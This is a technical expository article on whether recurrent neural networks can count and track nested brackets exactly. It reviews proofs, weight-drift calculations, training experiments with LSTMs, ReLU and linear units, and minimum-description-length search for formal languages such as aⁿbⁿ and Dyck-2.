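The printed formula is right when 1, 4 or 7 brackets are open, and too low in between. With three open, it gives 0.23, while the network gives 0.33. The grammar's true probability is 0.3 at every depth.

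At a threshold of ε = 0.005, the network rules out another opening bracket once 298 are open, so the shortest legal string it rejects has 299 opening brackets followed by 299 closing ones. A smaller threshold only moves the failure to a greater depth, which would be about 1.5 million for ε = 10⁻⁶.

No realistic test would reveal this. A string sampled from the grammar has about a 5 in 10¹¹¹ chance of being nested 299 deep, and the 50,000 strings in the test set almost certainly included none even 30 deep. The network scored 100% on that set. Lan and colleagues define this score, categorical accuracy, in two ways. In their text, a step is correct if every legal symbol has a probability of at least 0.005 and every illegal symbol has a probability below that. In the caption to their results, only the illegal symbols matter. Theorem 4.5 implies a score of 100% at every length under the caption's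 definition, but under the text's definition the 100% holds for the test set and not for the whole language.

The network accepts every Dyck-1 string and no others when the criterion is whether a symbol's probability is exactly 0. The theorem proves that illegal symbols have probability 0, and the table shows that legal symbols have a probability above 0 at any depth. As explained earlier, the aⁿbⁿ network passes with a fixed threshold but fails when the criterion is exact zeros.

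The Dyck-1 network's weakness comes from its output for closing brackets, not from its counter. If that output were a unit step, equal to 1 whenever a bracket is open, an opening bracket would have probability 1/3 at every depth. The network would then pass under both criteria, but it would be a different network from the one the search found.

### Where the search stopped

The 2022 paper has no theorem for aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. As discussed earlier, the evolved network's 99.9% accuracy is compatible with an error in every string, so there may be nothing to prove. Lan and colleagues attribute the imperfect accuracy to the search, since a fourth letter requires more input and output units, which gives the search more possible changes to try at each step.

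Two counters are also enough for four letters, so counting itself is not the obstacle. The first counter goes up during the a's, down during the b's, up again during the c's and down during the d's. It reaches 0 when the b's match the a's, and again when the d's match the c's. The second counter goes up during the b's and down during the c's, and it reaches 0 when the c's match the b's. A network built this way could have a trace table like the others.

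Dyck-2 is harder because it requires a stack. Before running the search, Lan and colleagues designed a network with a working stack by hand to confirm that the search space contained a solution. This network has 23 units, compared with 7 to 10 for the networks evolved in the earlier tasks. It also needed a new type of unit that multiplies its inputs and a new activation function that gives the remainder after division by 3.

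They doubled the search population and trained on 20,000 strings, but the search didn't find this network or an equally good one. On the MDL objective, where lower is better, the best network it found scored 148,497, against 147,804 for the hand-designed one. Since the hand-designed network was available and scored better, the fault lies with the search rather than the objective.

The network it did find had a categorical accuracy of 99.3% on 50,000 test strings, compared with 89.0% for the best standard network. Both had a cross-entropy of 1.19, close to the optimum of 1.18. Neither can be proved correct, since both made errors on the test set.

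Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be especially hard to evolve. A genetic search makes small changes to a network and keeps the ones that help. A partial counter can already improve predictions, but a network that can push and not pop may do no better than one with no stack. In that case, nothing would lead the search towards a complete stack. They mention adding a ready-made stack in a single evolutionary step as a possible remedy.

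### A stack inside one number

The hand-designed network stores the entire stack as one whole number in base 3, where the digit 2 stands for an open parenthesis and 1 for an open square bracket. To push a bracket, the network multiplies the number by 3 and adds the bracket's digit. To pop one, it subtracts the last digit and divides by 3. The last digit, which is the remainder after division by 3, always represents the bracket that must close next.

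The encoding doesn't use the digit 0, so that an empty stack, which has the value 0, has a different value from a stack of square brackets. In base 2, with 0 for a square bracket, the prefixes [ and [[ would both have the value 0.

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, store the stack as a fraction instead. For two kinds of bracket, they use base 5, with the digit 2 for one kind and 4 for the other. The table compares the two methods on the string ([()]), using the digit 2 for a parenthesis in both.

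| Symbol read | Still open | Whole number | In base 3 | Fraction | In base 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| [ | ([ | 7 | 21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| ( | ([( | 23 | 212 | 0.576 | 0.242 |
| ) | ([ | 7 | 21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| ] | ( | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can identify the most recent bracket in the fraction by comparing the fraction with fixed cutoffs, because that bracket is the first digit after the point and makes up most of the value. In the whole number, the most recent bracket is the last digit, which no cutoff can isolate. This is why Lan and colleagues needed the remainder function, while Korsky and Berwick use only ordinary ReLU units.

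With a fraction s and a digit d of 2 or 4, the updates are

$$\text{open: } s \to \frac{s+d}{5}, \qquad \text{close: } s \to 5s - d.$$

A simple recurrent network can't apply these updates with one unit, because its recurrent weight would have to be 1/5 for some symbols and 5 for others. Korsky and Berwick use two units, one for each formula. Each takes the sum of the two previous values as input. The input layer subtracts 5 from the first unit's input when the symbol is a closing bracket, and from the second's when it is an opening bracket. On a legal prefix, s is always below 1, so the subtraction makes the unit's input negative and the ReLU sets the unit to 0. At most one unit is therefore above 0, and its value is s.

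Their acceptance criterion is a yes/no output after the last symbol, so the proof also has to cover whatever follows an error. The network has four more units for this purpose. Two of them detect a wrong closing bracket:

$$\max(0,\; d - 5s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\; 5s - d - 1).$$

If the most recent open bracket has digit t, then 5s is at least t and less than t + 1. A closing bracket with d = t leaves both units at 0. If d is larger than t, the first unit is positive, and if d is smaller, the second is. This works because all the digits are even, so a wrong digit is off by at least 2. The last two units add up all the detectors' outputs so far.

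The output is the sum of all six units, and the network accepts a string if the output is exactly 0. None of the units can be negative, so an output of 0 means the stack is empty and no error has occurred. On ([)], for example, s is 0.88 when the parenthesis closes too early. The second detector is then 4.4 − 2 − 1 = 1.4, which stays in the running total whatever comes next.

Korsky and Berwick prove in this way that their network accepts exactly the well-matched strings, for any number of bracket types. One step in the published proof is incomplete, because they handle every wrong closing bracket with a lemma that covers only prefixes with open brackets. This leaves out a closing bracket that arrives when nothing is open. That case is easy to add, since s is then 0 and the first detector has the value d, which is positive.

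They also claim that such networks can recognise every context-free language, but the argument for this is weaker. It relies on the Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem, which shows that any context-free language can be built from well-matched brackets, a regular language and a relabelling of the symbols. Their network reads the brackets before the relabelling. If it read the language's own symbols instead, it might be unable to determine which bracket each one stands for. In a palindrome such as abba, an a in the first half acts as an opening bracket and an a in the second half as a closing one, and a network reading from left to right cannot determine where the middle is.

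Korsky and Berwick also construct a stack for the GRU, and their proof has to deal with approximate values. A GRU's gates are always below 1, so it can't multiply its state by 5 when a bracket closes. Korsky and Berwick therefore let the encoding shrink by a fixed factor at every symbol, and use a second unit, which shrinks at the same rate, to restore the scale at the output. The numbers soon become so small that tanh is nearly a straight line. After rescaling, the error for well-matched strings and their beginnings stays below a fixed bound at every length, and the bound can be made as small as required. However, the network needs more digits for every symbol it reads, even if the brackets are never nested deeply. The construction also needs infinitely large weights and a non-standard output function.

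Both of these networks, and the one by Lan and colleagues, were built by hand. They show that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can have a stack, but not whether training finds one. A stack also needs much more precision than a counter. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can exactly represent every whole number up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. That is enough for a counter on any string a computer could read, but a base-3 stack reaches the limit at 33 open brackets.

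### The reference networks of 2025

Abudy and colleagues started their 2025 experiments from networks that already solved the task, so the failed search did not prevent them from including a language of nested sums, a small fragment of English, and Dyck-2.

Lan and colleagues' starting network for aⁿbⁿ is the evolved one, so Theorem 4.1 applies to it. None of the 2022 theorems covers a network for Dyck-2, nested sums or English. They explain how their Dyck-2 stack works, but that explanation isn't a proof about the full set of weights. For these three tasks, the claim that a starting network is perfect is based on its design and its scores for strings up to a cut-off length.

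A proof for Dyck-2 would be longer than the one for aⁿbⁿ but would have the same form. Its invariant would be that the digits of the base-3 number represent the open brackets in order. Each push adds a digit and each pop removes one, so the induction has an opening case and a closing case for each kind of bracket. The proof would also have to show that the other units produce exactly these updates and the right probabilities.

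Nested sums might need only a small extension. If every pair of brackets contains exactly two terms, as in ((1+1)+1), the network has to record whether each open bracket's plus sign has already appeared. It can again store one of two digits per open bracket, and a plus sign changes the last digit from 1 to 2.

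## The exact weights counting needs, and why gradient descent misses them

The evolved counter for aⁿbⁿ has a recurrent weight of exactly 1, and each a adds exactly as much to the count as each b subtracts. El-Naggar and colleagues proved in 2023 that these are the only weights, apart from a change of scale, with which a single linear unit counts correctly. The networks they trained by gradient descent came close to these weights but did not reach them.

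### The only weights that work

Let U be the unit's recurrent weight, p the amount an opening bracket adds and q the amount a closing bracket adds:

$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + p \ \text{ after an opening bracket}, \qquad h_t = U h_{t-1} + q \ \text{ after a closing one}.$$

The unit starts at 0 and accepts a string if its final value is exactly 0. According to the theorem, it accepts exactly the strings with equally many opening and closing brackets if and only if

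$$U = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p}{q} = -1.$$

A few short strings are enough to show that the conditions are necessary. Suppose a unit handles all of them correctly:

| String | Final value | Must be | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | p | not 0 | p ≠ 0 |
| ) | q | not 0 | q ≠ 0 |
| | Up + q | 0 | q = −Up, so U ≠ 0 |
| (( | p(1 + U) | not 0 | U ≠ −1 |
| (()) | (1 + U)(U²p + q) | 0 | pU(U + 1)(U − 1) = 0 |

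Replacing q with −Up gives the last entry. One of its four factors must be 0, and the earlier rows rule out all of them except U − 1, so U = 1. The third row then gives q = −p. The published proof also uses the string(), but this adds no new condition, because the unit is back at 0 after the first pair and so must end at 0 after the second.

The other half of the proof uses induction to derive the formula mentioned earlier. If U = 1 and q = −p, each opening bracket adds p and each closing bracket subtracts p, so the value after n opening and m closing brackets is (n − m)p, which is 0 only when n = m.

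In her doctoral thesis, *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) uses the same strings to prove the earlier claim that a linear unit can't accept Dyck-1. Every string in the table is either in both languages or in neither, so a unit for Dyck-1 would need the same weights. But those weights also accept )(, which isn't in Dyck-1.

The theorem implies that a unit with an exact zero check is correct at every length if it handles these five strings correctly. A trained network has no exact zero check, because its output layer uses a cutoff, and values near 0 fall on the same side of the cutoff as 0.

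### A band around zero

Suppose the unit accepts a string whenever its final value is within some distance r of 0. The short strings no longer force the conditions, since a unit with U = 0.999 can pass all five. But the requirement that the unit be right at every length still does, as the possible values of U show:

- If U is above 1 or below −1, the value after n opening and n closing brackets grows without limit, unless p = 0. In that case the same strings in reverse order force q = 0 as well, and the unit accepts everything.
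- If U is between −1 and 1, old symbols fade. After n closing brackets, the value is close to q/(1 − U), whether n or n + 1 opening brackets came before. For large n, both values lie on the same side of this limit, so the unit accepts both strings or rejects both. (If p = q, it can't tell the brackets apart at all.)
- If U = −1, the strings (( and (()) both end at 0.
- If U = 1, the value after n pairs is n(p + q), which stays within the band for every n only if q = −p.

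Both equalities are therefore still necessary. The step p must also be larger than r, so that one surplus bracket takes the value out of the band. The same reasoning applies to a single cutoff that separates strings with surplus opening brackets from all others. A tolerance at the output only affects how long a string must be before wrong weights cause an error.

### How fast the count drifts

Let the steps be exactly +1 and −1, and let U be 1 − δ for some small δ. Every bracket's contribution then shrinks by a fraction δ with each later symbol. In a matched pair, the opening bracket comes first and shrinks more, by about δ times the distance to its partner. For n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, these distances are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1, which add up to n². The final value is therefore about −n²δ instead of 0. The exact formula is

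$$h = -\frac{\bigl(1-(1-\delta)^n\bigr)^2}{\delta}.$$

With a band of half a step and δ = 10⁻⁴, the error is 0.487 at n = 70 and 0.501 at n = 71, so at n = 71 the unit rejects the correct string and starts to accept the string with one closing bracket missing.

An error in the step sizes matters much less. If U = 1 and a closing bracket subtracts 1 − η instead of 1, each pair adds η to the final value, which is nη after n pairs. With η = 10⁻⁴, the error reaches half a step at n = 5,000.

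The error from U also depends on how deeply the brackets are nested. In strings like ()(), each bracket is next to its partner. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the unit handles nearly 50,000 such pairs before the error exceeds half a step, compared with 70 nested pairs. A test on long but shallow strings can therefore miss a recurrent weight that is clearly wrong.

The two kinds of error can also cancel. Suppose U = 1.001, which makes the count too high, and a closing bracket subtracts 1.02, which makes it too low. The first error alone would cause a failure at n = 23 and the second at n = 26. Together they cause no failure until n = 34, and at n = 20 the final value is only 0.004. A network trained on strings with n near 20 would appear more accurate with both errors than with just one.

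### The conditions for a ReLU unit

A ReLU unit's output can't go below 0, so extra closing brackets have no effect once the count is 0. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, therefore defined a language that fits this behaviour, semi-Dyck-1. It contains every string in which each opening bracket is matched with a later closing bracket, and it allows any number of extra closing brackets. For example, `)` and `)()` belong to it, but `)(` doesn't.

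A ReLU unit that accepts when its value is 0 recognises this language if and only if U = 1, q = −p and p is positive. The proof needs arbitrarily long strings, because the ReLU turns every negative total into 0 and short strings give only inequalities:

1. The strings ( and ) show that p > 0 and q ≤ 0, and (( shows that U > −1.
2. After n opening and n closing brackets the unit must be at 0 for every n. If U were above 1, the opening brackets would eventually outweigh the closing ones, so U ≤ 1.
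3. With one closing bracket fewer, the unit must be above 0 for every n. If U were below 1, the total would approach q/(1 − U), which is negative if q is, so U = 1.
4. With U = 1, the string gives p + q ≤ 0. But np + (n − 1)q must be positive for every n, which gives p + q ≥ 0. So q = −p.

The published version of step 3 omits the case q = 0, which is easy to exclude. If q were 0, the string would require U to be 0 or negative, and (() would wrongly end at 0.

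### What training reached

El-Naggar and colleagues trained linear units on all bracket strings of length 2, of lengths 2 and 4, or of lengths 2, 4 and 8. In one task, the network had to decide whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. In the other, it also had to distinguish strings with equal numbers of each from strings with fewer opening brackets. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs for networks without biases.

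| Longest training string | Two classes, 20 brackets | Two classes, 50 brackets | Three classes, 20 brackets | Three classes, 50 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

All the two-class networks had 100% accuracy on their training strings. Adding trainable biases didn't solve the problem of errors on longer strings. Networks with biases, trained on strings of up to 8 brackets, averaged 87.9% accuracy at 50 brackets for two classes and 76.5% for three.

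The weights came closer to meeting the two conditions as the training strings got longer, but didn't meet them. In the two-class task, the ratio p/q was above −1 on average, so closing brackets counted for more than opening ones.

Some three-class networks trained on up to 8 brackets scored 100% at 50 brackets. This is weak evidence of exact counting, because all the test strings had even length, so the counts of the two kinds of bracket never differed by exactly 1. A network's count could therefore be off by more than half a step without causing a wrong answer.

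The same group had tested larger networks on longer strings a year earlier. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained LSTMs, ReLU networks and GRUs with one hidden unit on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. On average, LSTMs made their first mistake at symbol 917, ReLU networks at 872 and GRUs at 473. The ReLU average covers only the best ten runs, since many others didn't learn the task at all. No LSTM or GRU got any of the 1,000-symbol strings completely right, and one ReLU network got four.

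The positions of the errors fit the drift calculation. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end. The forget gate acts as the recurrent weight of the memory, and since it is always below 1 in exact arithmetic, the count shrinks and reaches 0 too soon. The ReLU networks' recurrent weight can be above or below 1. They failed most often at the last bracket, where the count should have reached 0 but hadn't, though some failed earlier. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began.

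In the 2023 ReLU study, accuracy depended heavily on depth, meaning how high the count rose. Of 25 networks trained on semi-Dyck-1 from random weights with a squared-error objective, five learned the task. These five were right on all the semi-Dyck-1 test strings of 1,000 symbols, where the count reached about 7 on average. On Dyck-1 strings of the same length, where the count reached about 56 on average, their accuracy averaged 3.2%.

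Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, studied the problem using illegal strings. They trained LSTMs with a yes/no output on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For comparison, they also trained only the output layer, leaving the LSTM's own weights at their random starting values. These are the average accuracies over ten runs for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

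| Illegal strings | Whole LSTM trained | Only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Legal strings with some edits | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Right format with slightly wrong counts | 74.4% | 74.5% |

When the illegal strings differed from legal ones only in their counts, training the LSTM's own weights did not improve the score on average, although the best run reached 87.5%. A score of 99.3% on random illegal strings is therefore very little evidence of counting, since random weights already give 93.1%.

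Dave and colleagues attribute the failures to a collapse of the counter. In plots for Dyck-1, a memory entry changed steadily during a run of opening brackets, then lost the count when a closing bracket arrived. They also show that if the steps for a and b each settle at a fixed value, the final memory value after aⁿbⁿ is n times their sum. This is the same nη drift, which vanishes only if the steps are equal and opposite.

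They also argue that the visible state saturates, so the output layer can't distinguish one large count from the next. This is true, but it is a less convincing explanation because the output layer only has to distinguish 0 from 1 for aⁿbⁿ, as the hand-built LSTM shows. The more serious problem is that the memory itself loses the count.

### Why training leaves the exact weights

Gradient descent can move away from the exact weights even when it starts there. El-Naggar tested this with the linear unit on the two-class task, training networks with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy on strings of up to 8 brackets. Networks that started from the exact weights then scored 93.3% at 50 brackets, barely above the 92.7% for those that started from random weights.

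The output layer explains this, because an exact counter is at 0 after every balanced string, and without a bias the sigmoid turns 0 into 1/2. The target for a balanced string is 0, so the loss stays well above zero. If closing brackets count for slightly more than opening ones, balanced strings end below 0 and the loss falls. This would also explain the ratio above −1 in the trained networks.

El-Naggar then replaced the sigmoid with an output clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and trained with squared error. At the exact weights, this output equals the target on every string, so the loss and its gradient are both 0. Networks that started from the exact weights stayed there and scored 100%.

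When trained from random weights on strings of up to 8 brackets, the clipped version averaged 88.3% on strings of 50 brackets, with some runs scoring 100% and others 50%, which is chance. Even the perfect runs may not have found the exact weights. Clipping makes the loss zero for any weights that put balanced training strings at or below 0 and strings with surplus opening brackets at or above 1. A closing step that is 1% too large meets both requirements on strings of 8 brackets, so training doesn't correct it.

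El-Naggar and colleagues measured the loss of ReLU networks around the exact weights, varying the recurrent weight from 0.9995 to 1.0005 and the opening step from 0.98 to 1.02. With the exact weights, the network made no mistakes on strings of 1,000 symbols, but both squared error and cross-entropy were lower at other weights they tested. For a complete string, the exact network outputs σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, while the target is 0.

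Training therefore moved the weights away from their exact values. Before training, the exact network was right on every Dyck-1 string of 1,000 symbols. After training, its average accuracy was 2.9% with cross-entropy and 1.2% with squared error. Among 12 networks that learned the task from random weights, the recurrent weights clustered around 1 and the ratio p/q was slightly above −1 on average. When the two deviated from their exact values, both tended to be too high. As in the example with U = 1.001, these errors push the count in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel on the training strings.

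### Does training have any chance of hitting an exact value?

There is also a general argument that training can't produce exact counting. The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, and after any fixed number of updates the possible weights are still spread over a region with volume, unless the updates squeeze a whole region onto a thinner set. The weights that satisfy U = 1 and p + q = 0 form a set with no volume, just as a line has no area, so the probability of landing exactly on them is zero.

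This argument is correct in exact arithmetic for a linear or ReLU unit, but it doesn't explain the size of the error. Gradient descent on the simple loss (U − 1)² also has probability zero of reaching U = 1 after a fixed number of steps from a random start, except at one special step size, yet it can get arbitrarily close. The networks described above missed by enough to show within 1,000 symbols, and the position of the loss minimum better explains an error that large.

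On a computer the probability is slightly above zero, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. If training left U evenly spread over an interval of width 0.01 around 1, about one run in 100,000 would give exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The two steps would also have to match.

Rounding the trained weights to whole numbers makes it much easier to reach the exact weights, but only if training ends close to them. El-Naggar added random noise of up to 0.1 to the exact weights of the linear unit and then trained it with the clipped output. Its accuracy on 19 longer strings was 54.4%, and rounding each weight to the nearest whole number raised this to 100%. When training started from random weights, rounding didn't help, with an accuracy of 42.1%.

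For LSTMs, the argument from probability fails on a real computer because a sigmoid gate with a large enough input rounds to exactly 1. Dave and colleagues estimate that this happens at an input of about ln(1/ε), where ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer can store. That is about 16 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36 in 64-bit. By a similar calculation, tanh rounds to exactly ±1 in 32-bit arithmetic once its input reaches about 9 in magnitude.

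Suppose the inputs to the forget and input gates are always comfortably above 16, and the input to the proposal is above 9 for an opening bracket and below −9 for a closing one. The memory then goes up or down by exactly 1 with each bracket, until the count is too large for the number format. These conditions are inequalities, so they hold throughout an unbounded region of weights with nonzero volume. The hand-built LSTM, with its weights of 127, is far inside this region.

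The drift formula shows how far training would have to push a forget gate to get there. The table assumes that the band is half a step and that no other error cancels the drift.

| Nested brackets the LSTM must handle | Largest gap between gate and 1 | Input to the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (a string of 50 symbols) | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 |
| 50 (100 symbols) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 |
| 500 (1,000 symbols) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.1 |
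| Any number, in 32-bit arithmetic | rounds to 0 | about 16 |

On training strings of up to 50 symbols, a gate input of about 7 is enough to avoid errors. Raising the input further can still lower the loss a little, but the gradient becomes very small because the slope of the sigmoid is about equal to the remaining gap between the gate's value and 1. With plain gradient descent, if the loss pushes the gate towards 1 with constant strength, each tenfold reduction of the gap takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. The 2022 experiments used Adam, which rescales the gradient and may weaken this effect. But the loss of the LSTMs also fell more and more slowly, and training for 100 passes through the data instead of 30 brought no benefit in the runs where it was tried.

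In those experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues found saturation in only a few networks, and none of their LSTMs handled a single string of 1,000 symbols, even after longer training. They call their inspection cursory and don't report the gate values, so their results don't show how close the gates came to saturation. The inspection also covered only LSTMs with one hidden unit, trained with one method on short strings.

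The LSTM that Gers and colleagues trained with a Kalman filter may be an exception. It was correct up to n = 10,000. If it counted through a forget gate and nothing else in the network corrected the drift, the gate had to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1, close enough to round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Anyone with the weights of a trained LSTM could check directly whether its gates saturate. Every entry of the visible state lies between −1 and 1, so the weights give a lower bound on each gate's input that holds for every string. If that bound is high enough, the gate equals 1 at every step.

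## Choosing the network with the shortest description

Gradient descent barely distinguishes a recurrent weight of 0.9998 from a weight of 1, because the two give almost the same loss on short strings. The networks with proofs came from a different objective, minimum description length (MDL), which penalizes 0.9998 much more than 1 because it takes more bits to write. Lan and colleagues encoded each candidate network as a string of bits, added the number of bits needed to encode the training data using that network, and searched for the network with the smallest total.

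### What the score counts

The data part is the cross-entropy from earlier, measured in bits and summed over all symbols instead of averaged. The evolved aⁿbⁿ network gives aaabbb a probability of 0.147, so that string adds −log₂ 0.147, or 2.8 bits.

The network part lists the number of units, then each unit's activation function, bias and outgoing links. Each link has a target, a weight and one bit marking it as forward or recurrent. A linear activation takes 0 bits, squaring takes 2, ReLU, sigmoid and rounding down take 4 each, and the unit step takes 8. Lan and colleagues chose these bit counts by hand to match an intuitive idea of simplicity.

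Weights are fractions, stored as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The code for a whole number n is ⌈log₂ n⌉ ones, then a zero, then n in binary. The ones announce how long the number is, so a reader can tell where it ends without a separator. Here are the codes for the evolved counter's weight of 2 and for the slightly wrong 1.999 considered earlier:

| Weight | Sign | Numerator | Denominator | Total |
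|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/1 | 1 | 1 0 10 | 0 1 | 7 bits |
| 1999/1000 | 1 | 11111111111 0 11111001111 | 1111111111 0 1111101000 | 45 bits |

With 1.999, the network makes exactly the same predictions as the correct one up to n = 999, so the two have the same cross-entropy on the training strings, where n is at most 22. But under MDL, the correct network's total description is 38 bits shorter.

The usual penalties on weights measure their size instead. L1 adds up the absolute values and L2 adds up the squares. Abudy and colleagues compare 0.1, or 1/10, with 0.02234, or 1117/50,000. By the formula above, the first takes 12 bits and the second takes 57, but L1 and L2 both penalize the second less because it is smaller.

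### The genetic search

Changing a weight from 2 to 1.999 lengthens its code from 7 bits to 45, so the score has no useful gradient. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm with 250 separate populations ("islands") of 500 networks each. The first networks had random links and no hidden units. At each step, the algorithm drew two networks from an island, copied the one with the better score, changed the copy at random, and replaced the worse one with it. A change could add or remove a unit, link or bias, swap an activation function, or alter the numerator, denominator or sign of a weight. Occasionally, the islands exchanged two networks.

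A run lasted 25,000 generations, with 500 such steps per island in each generation, or about 3 billion networks in total. Because the weights are fractions, a single change can set a weight to exactly 1 or 2.

Lan and colleagues used 84 standard configurations for comparison, combining three architectures (Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs), four sizes from 2 to 128 hidden units, and seven penalty settings (no penalty, or L1 or L2 at three strengths each). The best of them had a test cross-entropy of 0.510 bits per symbol on aⁿbⁿ after training on 500 strings, compared with 0.258 for the evolved network. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the standard networks also had fixed wiring and a softmax output, and were trained by gradient descent.

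### The same search with other objectives

Lan and colleagues therefore reran the search on aⁿbⁿ and changed only the objective. Losses are in bits per symbol. A correct network has a lower loss on the long test strings than on the training strings because the first b, the symbol with the highest loss, occurs only once per string, and that loss is averaged over more symbols in a longer string.

| Objective | Training loss | Test loss | Hidden units | Connections |
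|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size alone | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Data fit alone | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| Data fit + L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| Data fit + L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Data fit + network size (MDL) | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

The first network has no connections, so all its outputs are 0 and each symbol gets a probability of 1/3. Its loss is log₂ 3, or 1.585.

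The second network fits the training data better than the true probabilities do, but its test loss is infinite because it gave probability 0 to a symbol that occurred. On the training data, its advantage over the MDL network is 0.008 bits per symbol, or about 30 bits over the roughly 3,800 symbols in 500 strings. Encoding its 299 connections takes more than 2,000 bits, even at the minimum of 8 bits each, so its total description is longer than the MDL network's.

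This is the best evidence that the objective matters, since all five runs used the same fractions, activation functions and search procedure. But it is limited to one language, and the paper doesn't report the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties.

### 3,360 trained LSTMs and one built by hand

In 2024, Lan and colleagues tested whether the same would hold for a standard architecture. They trained LSTMs with three memory entries, as many as their hand-built LSTM had, in 3,360 configurations. The configurations combined four training set sizes, seven penalty settings, four dropout rates (the share of units randomly switched off during training), three rules for stopping early, two ways of drawing the starting weights and five random seeds.

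The network with the lowest validation loss was trained without a penalty or dropout, and its training stopped early. It is the LSTM from earlier, which was trained on n up to 21 and fails from n = 73, where it starts to accept strings with one b missing.

Lan and colleagues then compared it with the hand-built LSTM under each objective. They drew two random directions in weight space, evaluated a 51 by 51 grid of networks around each LSTM, and recorded the lowest loss on each grid. The third column is for the best LSTM trained without early stopping.

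| Objective | Around the hand-built LSTM | Around the best trained LSTM | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1, strength 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2, strength 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

On the grid around the hand-built network, the lowest point was the network itself only under MDL. Under L2 it was a network with 99.87% accuracy, which is what a network would score on n = 1 to 1,500 if it missed only the end of every string. Under L1 the lowest point had 100% accuracy at a strength of 0.1, 96% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.

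The penalties were so strong that an LSTM with all its weights at zero would score better than every L1 and L2 entry above. It gives each symbol a probability of 1/3, which is a cross-entropy of 1.10 in the units of this table, and it has no penalty. At these strengths, the objectives therefore rank a blank network above any network that counts. Weakening the penalty wouldn't put the hand-built LSTM first, because the LSTM trained without early stopping has both a lower cross-entropy and much smaller weights, so it scores better at any strength.

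### A shorter LSTM that is wrong

The MDL result is less certain than it looks in the table. A step in a random direction turns round numbers such as 127 into long fractions, so almost every other point on the grid has a longer description than the hand-built network in the centre. Any network made of round numbers that fits the training strings would probably look like a minimum on such a grid, even if it failed on longer strings.

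The hand-built LSTM's description becomes 128 bits shorter if every 127 is replaced with 7 and every 254 with 14, because this changes 16 weights and shortens the code for each by 8 bits. The forget gate then equals σ(7), about 0.9991, so the counter leaks a little at each step. The leak has little effect on strings with n up to 21, and the encoded length of the training data changes by at most about one bit. At n = 26, however, the network predicts # one b too early.

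This network therefore has a better MDL score than the correct one on a training set like theirs. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that a network might score better on MDL but perform worse, though they thought this unlikely with a reasonable encoding.

The evolved networks avoid this problem because their building blocks happen to give the exact solution a short description, so MDL selects it. A linear or ReLU counter needs a recurrent weight of exactly 1, which takes 5 bits to encode, and no other weight has a shorter code. An LSTM can only approach 1 by feeding a large number into a sigmoid, and large numbers take more bits to encode.

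### Starting from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues asked which objectives would keep a correct network if the search already had one. In their first experiment, they placed the correct network in a population of random ones and let the genetic search change wiring and weights. They trained on 500 strings per task. The table gives the length of the network's description before and after the search with MDL, and how far the test loss of each objective's final network was from optimal. An asterisk marks a network that gave probability 0 to a symbol that occurred.

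| Task | Bits before | Bits after (MDL) | MDL | L1 | L2 | Data fit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2%* | 11.4%* | 13.0%* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%* | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5%* | 10.7%* | 15.1%* |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1%* | 21.3%* | 12.5%* |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0%* | 1.4%* | 7.0%* |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0%* | 12.6%* | 21.0%* | 39.4%* |

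MDL came closest to the optimum on every task, but it didn't always select the correct network. For Dyck-2, it replaced the network that had a working stack with one that was 252 bits shorter and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training data. For English, the network it selected assigned probability 0 to a word in a grammatical sentence.

When data are scarce, the faulty Dyck-2 network scores better on the MDL objective than the correct one because its description is shorter. In a second experiment, where only weights could change, MDL shortened the correct network to 490 bits without changing the number of bits needed to encode the data. It was still 163 bits longer than the faulty network. The faulty network needs 0.02 to 0.05 more bits to encode each string, depending on whether the training or test strings are used, so the correct one would start to score better at between 3,500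 and 9,300 strings. Lan and colleagues had used 20,000 strings for Dyck-2 in 2022.

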